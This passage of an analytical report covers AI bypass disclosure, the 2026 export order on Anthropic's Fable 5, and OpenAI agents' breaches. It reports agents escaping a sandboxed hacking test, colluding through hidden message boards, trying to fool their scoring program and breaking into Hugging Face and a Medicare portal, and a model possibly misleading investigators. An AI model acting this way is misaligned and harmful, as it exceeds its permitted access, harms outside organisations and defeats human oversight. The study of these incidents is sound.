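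More than 100 security leaders and experts, by SC Media's count, signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They asked Cairncross and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to lift the order and commit to an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks. They also argued that cutting off access could slow down the people who repair software. The order did hinder that work, but the effect was limited at first. Anthropic's other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's partners could probably continue much of their work.

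Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had an interest in how the government treated bypasses, because his company's models have them too. According to Herrera and Nolan, he had not commented publicly on the dispute by 18 June. On 17 June, he sat next to Trump at a G7 meeting where Amodei reportedly urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

### Export controls on a model that never leaves the building

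Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. Under the "deemed export" standard, the government also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

Lutnick's letter required approval before Anthropic made either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and it warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic would have needed approval to give access to a Canadian engineer in its own San Francisco office, just as it would for a customer in Toronto. Americans in the United States could have kept using both models under the order, but Anthropic had no reliable way to distinguish them from other users in real time.

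Scientific American quotes Peter Swire, a specialist in privacy and cybersecurity law, as saying the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". If he is right, officials used a law about foreigners to recall the model domestically, which no other law clearly allowed.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who might misuse a model. The order in principle let an American criminal use Fable 5, but it barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to repair the safeguards.

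Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers a hosted model. An ordinary export transfers something to the buyer, such as a machine, a design or a copy of a program, but a customer of Fable 5 sends a request to a data centre and gets text back while the model stays where it is. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly those that people use through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). He called the order's legal basis "very shaky".

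The government could answer that a hostile user gains much the same ability whether the model runs on his own computer or somebody else's, and companies can't safely assume that this argument would fail. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a business may make a deemed export if its internal software passes a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. The business might not know which model its software is using.

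Bullock's other doubt concerns free speech, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected expression. That argument may also apply poorly to Fable 5, since Anthropic doesn't publish its code. Scientific American draws a parallel with the early 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption products as munitions, and Americans could use products at home that they couldn't share abroad. The Clinton administration loosened many of those controls later in the decade. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and Anthropic complied with them, which left the legal questions open.

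The export-control order was convenient for officials because it took one letter, had immediate effect, and didn't require them to publish their evidence. The same features make it a bad way to handle a technical disagreement, because the company can't correct a mistake in reasoning that it hasn't seen.

### How the dispute ended

Over the weekend after the order, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown spent hours on calls with Lutnick and Cairncross, according to *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). A senior White House official said the speed of a resolution was "up to Anthropic". The company may have found it hard to know whom it had to satisfy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Cairncross holding technical meetings in Washington while clashing with Bessent.

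Politico reported that by Thursday 18 June the two sides were working on a deal. Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a set of US organisations. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but its earlier return makes sense if officials cared most about who could use each model. Anthropic knew who the Mythos 5 users were, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

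Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The 99% figure covers only that technique, not bypasses that nobody had found. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to restrict the model.

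The new classifier wrongly blocks more of users' ordinary programming requests. Anthropic made the fix the government had asked for, but the two did not agree on how serious the problem had been. Anthropic still maintained that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work.

Anthropic made four commitments alongside the new classifier:

- It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own technical staff to help the testers.
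- It will quickly notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for official tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

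The promise to notify officials is the most relevant to what went wrong in June. If it had applied then, a technical office might have heard about Amazon's finding from Anthropic, with test results from other models attached, before Bessent heard about it from Jassy. But Anthropic promises to report only significant findings, and it thought this one was minor, so it could still have kept quiet.

### The effect on OpenAI and other developers

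The official who told Axios that no other model exceeded Mythos's level added that any future model that did would need to go through the government before release. That demand went further than the voluntary review order, and it came from an unnamed official, not a published rule. It gave OpenAI a reason to be careful with GPT-5.6, which the company released through a limited rollout. If officials object to a model that only a small group is using, the developer can withdraw it without cutting off millions of customers. OpenAI may also have had its own safety or commercial reasons for going slowly.

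Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reports. In the risk hypothesis described earlier, such an order raises $r$, the loss from cooperating with someone who doesn't reciprocate. Anthropic had let American officials test Fable 5's safeguards and had said publicly that people would find bypasses, but it still received the order. However, a company that hides a bypass now has to consider that a customer might report it to the treasury secretary.

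Outside researchers who find bypasses have few established ways to report them. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most AI developers exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic now runs a disclosure programme for hacking-related bypasses of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but researchers needn't sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. The article praises these terms and calls for similar programmes for other dangers, such as biological weapons.

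The British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before they lost access, and several French politicians called for AI that other countries could not switch off. According to aicentral, two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot, released new open-weight models within about a day of the order. Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. The order kept Fable 5 away from foreign attackers for less than three weeks, and some of the foreign customers it cut off may have moved to models that the United States does not control.

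### A common scale for bypasses

Anthropic and the officials had no agreed way to say how bad a bypass was. As part of the settlement, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A bypass gets a score on each of four questions:

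- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

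If Anthropic's tests were right, other models could do everything Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, and that last rule would have decided the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. Officials could still have rejected the score, but they would have had to name an ability the other models lacked. CAISI could have tested that claim, which would have been much easier to settle than whether a bypass is "narrow".

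The draft's own example, Log4Shell, helps show a weakness in the capability question. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software, became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find it that month would have rated as serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That is sensible for a well-known flaw, but a bypass's score would also fall if several companies released models as capable as Mythos with weak safeguards. A bypass of any one model would then add little to what the others already offered, even though the public would be in more danger.

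The scale also grades one bypass at a time. It doesn't measure how serious it is that a company's safeguards failed two days after launch, which seems to be a large part of what alarmed the White House.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a common framework in November 2026 (Kumari, *Explained*). *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws, and reports that it grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum invited comments until 21 December, so developers and officials can't yet treat the framework as settled. It is also an industry document, so even if every developer adopts it, the American government will still have to decide what score would justify another order like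 the one of 12 June, and whether to tell the companies beforehand.

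## The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches: who was told, and when

On 18 June 2026, while Anthropic and the White House still disagreed over Fable 5, an OpenAI agent got around the access restrictions on a government statistics site belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. The agent, a model that works through a task on its own using tools such as a web browser, had been looking up public spending on medicines. On 8 July, other OpenAI agents began to reach the internet from the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

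Anthropic found a danger in Mythos Preview by testing it, and then decided whom to tell. OpenAI was also running tests, but it learned what these agents would do from their breaches of other organisations' computers. Hugging Face discovered its breach before OpenAI did.

### Hugging Face knew before OpenAI did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Most of the other dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

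| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI's responders find that a server in the test environment is compromised; OpenAI reports the software flaw to the server software's maker, JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data |
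| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The alert on 19 July had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. By then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which triggered the alert. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have continued for some time to believe that its only connection to the breach was as a Hugging Face customer.

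The two companies were in touch on 17 July, when OpenAI asked about its own data, three days before either knew that they were investigating the same event. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders called Hugging Face about some stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw that name. If it was before 17 July, the two security teams could have identified the source by talking that day.

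The FBI heard about the intrusion from Hugging Face, the victim. The company said in a 16 July post that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment for Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. So for some days, federal investigators probably had a report of an attack by an unknown party while OpenAI, which could have identified the attacker, didn't yet know there was anything to report.

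No comparable date is public for CISA or for other AI developers. The chapter on the initial response in OpenAI's report describes work with Hugging Face, JFrog, the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers, but does not mention the FBI, CISA or any rival developer. OpenAI may still have contacted some of them. Any it did not contact found out when the public did, on 21 July, and received few details. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and that AI executives were asking OpenAI for more details. The full technical report came 36 days after the first admission.

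### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

In July, Reuters reported that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and when OpenAI realised its technology was responsible. OpenAI's August report gave an earlier date for the first signs, placing them in the spring.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on a server that OpenAI had provided for downloading software packages. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, other agents wrote to Hugging Face using access tokens that its users had exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July attack.

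On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Eight days later they found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

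According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or its significance at the time. Some staff had seen the behaviour at least six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so much of OpenAI's apparent ignorance was a failure to pass news between teams. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this more bluntly as missing the signs and failing to act on them.

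OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its software within a day of discovering the compromise. Security teams routinely report such flaws through an established process. But the incident also showed that agents could find a new flaw in commercial software and use it to take over a server. There seems to have been no obvious place to report that capability, even inside the company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a government coordinator, which would have given OpenAI somewhere to report it, provided that the responders had recognised it as worth reporting.

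OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the people who received the June alert decided to let the test continue. The new procedure addresses this more directly, since OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

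### What the outside investigators could check

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release redacted records of what the agents had done, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI chose to let a few outsiders read the records on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Both organisations study AI safety. The three researchers took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

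OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI added the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It could remove any information that wasn't already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the published report. A statement at the top of the published report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

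Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had described them in July as searching Hugging Face for answers. A developer would therefore not have removed that motive by hiding its answer keys better.

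OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out what this selection could miss and asked for more. On their last visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 transcripts in total. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to their senders and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

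There was still a lot they couldn't check:

- They couldn't run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, which was sensible containment but also prevented outsiders from reproducing its behaviour.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for data.
- The transcripts were too long for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had supplied the other 5% of the agents. The investigators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.
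- The message boards in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response were all outside the agreed scope.

None of the seven questions concerned who was told. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims wasn't part of their job. They did find evidence in the transcripts that the agents lost access on 13 July, the date Hugging Face also reports. Public information about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI.

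Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about their dependence on the company. They write that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Network research suggests that any broker that needs a developer's permission to work will face this pressure. Because they disclosed it, readers can make some allowance for it, but they can't tell how much it affected the report.

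According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators had most of the relevant transcripts and spoke at some length with nine researchers. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and their investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training.

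### Eighty-four days

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases of agents doing things they shouldn't. It found the Medicare breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. These dates come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

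The Australian government announced the Medicare breach in late September. OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Most of the anger was about the delay and the way OpenAI had reported the breach, by writing to a public mailbox that researchers use to report potential security weaknesses. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about both to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

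OpenAI first attributed the delay between discovering the breach and giving notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter, so they looked for technical people to tell, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Kwon apologised and said the response "was not good enough".

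OpenAI's use of the mailbox is easier to defend than the delay. Services Australia's policy *Report a cyber security system risk* asks anyone who finds a weakness in the agency's systems to report it as soon as possible, and a stranger with a technical finding would reasonably use the address provided. But a company whose own software has broken into a government system isn't in the same position. The agency took five days to tell the national cybersecurity experts, and OpenAI could have saved that time by phoning them directly.

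Services Australia has itself been slow to report data breaches. Auditors found that it had reported 117 of 165 notifiable breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 30 days was shorter than the delay in any of those 117 cases, though the agency was reporting under a different scheme.

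### Not knowing and not telling

The two breaches divide quite differently into time before OpenAI knew and time before it told the victim.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the breach to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days | 54 days |
| From that discovery to notice to the victim | Same day | 30 days |
| Total | 9 days | 84 days |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the breach as soon as it understood what had happened, and told the public a day later. The delay occurred because OpenAI did not know what had happened, although the earlier signals make that a weaker excuse.

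About 36% of the Medicare delay came after OpenAI knew of the breach but before it told Services Australia, and this part was probably more harmful per day than the rest. For a month, OpenAI, a foreign company, was the only organisation known to be aware of a way into a government portal. Hugging Face had discovered its own breach and was already repairing the damage when OpenAI called, but Services Australia apparently didn't know about the Medicare breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

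OpenAI had some reason to want to establish the facts first. It was searching about 50 petabytes of records by October, and has since informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. If many of those warnings had been wrong, the recipients would have wasted time on them and paid less attention to the next one. But OpenAI's experience in July is an argument against waiting. It contacted Hugging Face while still unsure of the connection, and Hugging Face's answer about the credentials did much to confirm it. A victim has logs that the developer lacks, so telling the victim is often the quickest way to check.

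OpenAI may also have had a less flattering reason to wait, since reporting such a breach means reporting a possible crime. The Australian government did set up a taskforce to consider whether an offence had occurred. That legal risk would give any developer's lawyers a reason to want the facts settled before the company reported the breach, though nothing public shows that it influenced OpenAI's timing.

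OpenAI talked a good deal about openness during those 30 days. Its Hugging Face report, published on 26 August, included a plan to clarify who in the company decides on notifying affected parties. On 5 September, five days before Services Australia received its email, OpenAI confirmed after a Reuters investigation that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, and said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

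### Pauses, inquiries and a new rule

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack, and on 25 July it stopped training or running the main model and others derived from it. Staff found another saved version still in use and switched it off on 29 July. These pauses, like the August pause in some GPT-6 Astra work, applied to particular models and kinds of work, and OpenAI decided for itself when each could resume.

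After the breaches, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena and other US states made their own requests, according to Axios. Australia opened a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate, and its taskforce was to review whether the breach there broke the law and how the government handles AI-related breaches. The parliamentary committee that heard from Kwon was already examining AI more generally. It also questioned Anthropic, which said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. One developer's disclosure had evidently prompted another to check for similar breaches, which is a good reason to tell competitors early.

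Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even with partial information, and then work through the facts with them. He also said the company would support compulsory reporting of such incidents, which Australia was considering. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it could find more old breaches.

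OpenAI had already had one chance to apply the new rule. The week before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited real-time monitoring, which raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it isn't meant to. In the Medicare case, 54 of the 84 days passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, so a promise to notify at once could have shortened the delay by at most 30 days.

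## Legal duties to report, and why voluntary disclosure falls short

OpenAI waited 30 days to report the Medicare breach, then told an Australian committee that it would support a legal duty to report such incidents. Economists have a simple model of when a company will volunteer bad news, which shows fairly precisely what a legal duty has to add.

### Why the most dangerous firms stay silent

Suppose developers' new models have danger levels from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each developer knows its model's level and wants the regulator to think it is low. A developer can prove the level or stay silent, but it can't lie. If it stays silent, the regulator assumes its model has the average danger level of all the silent developers' models.

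If no developer discloses its level, the regulator assumes the average, level 3, for everyone. Developers at levels 1 and 2 disclose because they look better by doing so. The average among the remaining developers rises to 4, so those at level 3 now benefit from disclosing too. The average then rises to 4.5, developers at level 4 disclose, and the regulator can infer that any developer still silent is at level 5. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. No law is needed if disclosure is free and the regulator can check it.

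Now suppose that disclosure adds a burden of 1, on the same scale as danger. A level 1 developer bears a total of 2 if it discloses and 3 if it stays silent, so it discloses. The average danger of the silent developers rises to 3.5, so level 2, which bears 3 by disclosing, discloses too. The average is then 4. Level 3 would also bear 4 by disclosing, so it gains nothing and stays silent along with levels 4 and 5. Robert Verrecchia analyzed disclosure with this kind of added burden in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983).

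Whether a level 3 developer discloses depends on what the regulator expects. If the regulator expects it to disclose, the regulator will treat a silent developer as level 4.5, which makes disclosure worthwhile for level 3. Developers at the top two levels stay silent whatever the regulator expects. A level 4 developer would bear 5 by disclosing, and 5 is also the worst the regulator could assume if it stayed silent. Even a moderate cost of disclosure therefore silences the developers that the regulator most needs to hear from.

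In general, a developer at level $d$ speaks when $d + c < s$, where $c$ is the cost of disclosure and $s$ is the silent average. If silence carries an expected penalty of $f$, the condition becomes

$$d + c < s + f.$$

When $f$ equals $c$, the two cancel out, and the result is the same as when a developer loses nothing by reporting. A legal duty therefore works if the expected penalty for not reporting is at least as large as the loss from reporting, and if the duty covers the findings that matter. That loss can be large, because a report may expose trade secrets, leak to attackers, or lead to an order like the one against Fable 5.

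Ronald Dye gave a further reason for silence in 1985, which applies even when disclosure is free: the regulator may not know whether the developer has anything to disclose. Suppose only half of developers have tested their models. Those that tested and found level 1, 2 or 3 will speak. The silent group then consists of the untested half, whose average is 3, and the tested developers at levels 4 and 5, who are a fifth of the total and average 4.5. The overall average is

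$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 4.5}{0.7} \approx 3.4,$$

so developers at levels 4 and 5 look safer if they hide among those that haven't tested. A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to test at all.

The model doesn't fit every finding. Anthropic volunteered that Mythos Preview was dangerous, perhaps partly because an AI system that can break into an operating system is evidently also very good at programming. A company has less to gain from reporting that its safeguards failed or that its agents ignored their instructions, so the model probably describes those cases better.

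### What voluntary promises have produced

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

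The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The results on information sharing were much more uneven:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

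All 16 companies had joined a government-run consortium, which was enough to meet the first indicator. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last indicator, because of their 2024 testing agreements with CAISI.

A zero here means that a company published no evidence, and the companies had never promised to publish most of this evidence. Some may have shared information privately. The figures are also old, and by the same standard, the agreements that Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed with CAISI in May 2026 would raise the last row to at least 4 of 16. But an agreement to allow testing doesn't show what a company will disclose when it finds something alarming itself.

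In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' own safety policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. On the criterion for sharing information with other companies and governments, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less.

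OpenAI scored 10% on that criterion, although it had come first in the White House study. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for signing a testing agreement, but its policy mentioned working with governments without specifying what it would share. This matters because officials most need a specific promise when relations are bad or the news is embarrassing.

Companies can also rewrite these promises. In February 2025, xAI's policy committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, the wording had become "we may notify". Anthropic's 90% score is based partly on a promise to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard, but that promise appears to come from a policy Anthropic has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promised.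 Still, the policies gave officials little basis for predicting which companies would notify them.

### Duties after an incident

Four laws now turn some of these promises into legal duties. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. The other three are American state laws: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, whose final form is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws.

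The state laws define a "critical safety incident" in four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
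- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt. The table compares the duties to report incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
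| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
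| In effect | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to the appropriate police or public safety agency. The Illinois penalties and dates come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour limit a marked departure from California's law. California starts the clock when the developer discovers the incident, while New York starts it when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Illinois does the same as New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company in New York or Illinois therefore can't delay its report for a month while it validates the facts.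 The report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York and California both let the developer amend it later.

The narrow definition of a reportable incident weakens these rules. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, and neither is known to have caused anything near $1 billion in damage. The state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report either breach unless the agents' behaviour met the test for deceiving the developer.

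New York nearly adopted a broader trigger for reporting. An earlier version of the act, also published by the New York State Senate, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the first kind listed involved a model acting autonomously. Agents that break out of a test and attack another company would plausibly have counted. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole bill with wording almost identical to California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, but the final act uses California's definition.

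California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Under the AI Act, the Commission and national authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, with rules on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for developers, but an incident report is of little use if it stays in one office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California may pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't require it to.

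### Duties that don't wait for harm

The same laws require developers to provide some information before anything goes wrong, but most of these duties depend on a model's size or release date. None of them requires a developer to report a dangerous ability just because it has found one.

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a large model well before its release. But the amount of computation is only a rough proxy for ability, and a notice sent during training can't include what testers haven't found yet.

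Companies that sign the code of practice also give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks and safeguards, generally by the time they put the model on the European market. The state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and say how far outside evaluators were involved, before or when they release a new model. This partly deals with Dye's problem, since the regulator can see which assessments a released model has had. But a company can comply on the day of release, which gives officials no time to prepare.

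The most relevant state duty for unreleased models requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. The summaries are confidential. An early version of the California bill would have made the assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

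California lets the developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer notifies the state in writing. In New York, the state office has to agree. New York's office may also send the summaries to other government bodies. California's law allows this for incident reports and reports from employees but doesn't mention the summaries, and it restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's office can therefore act as a broker, in the sense used earlier, for the summaries, while California's may not be allowed to share them.

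### One discovery under four laws

Suppose that in February 2027 a company with $2 billion in revenue finishes training a model, using $2 \times 10^{26}$ calculations. In a sealed test, the model finds serious flaws in a widely used operating system. The company hasn't released the model, and nobody has exploited the flaws.

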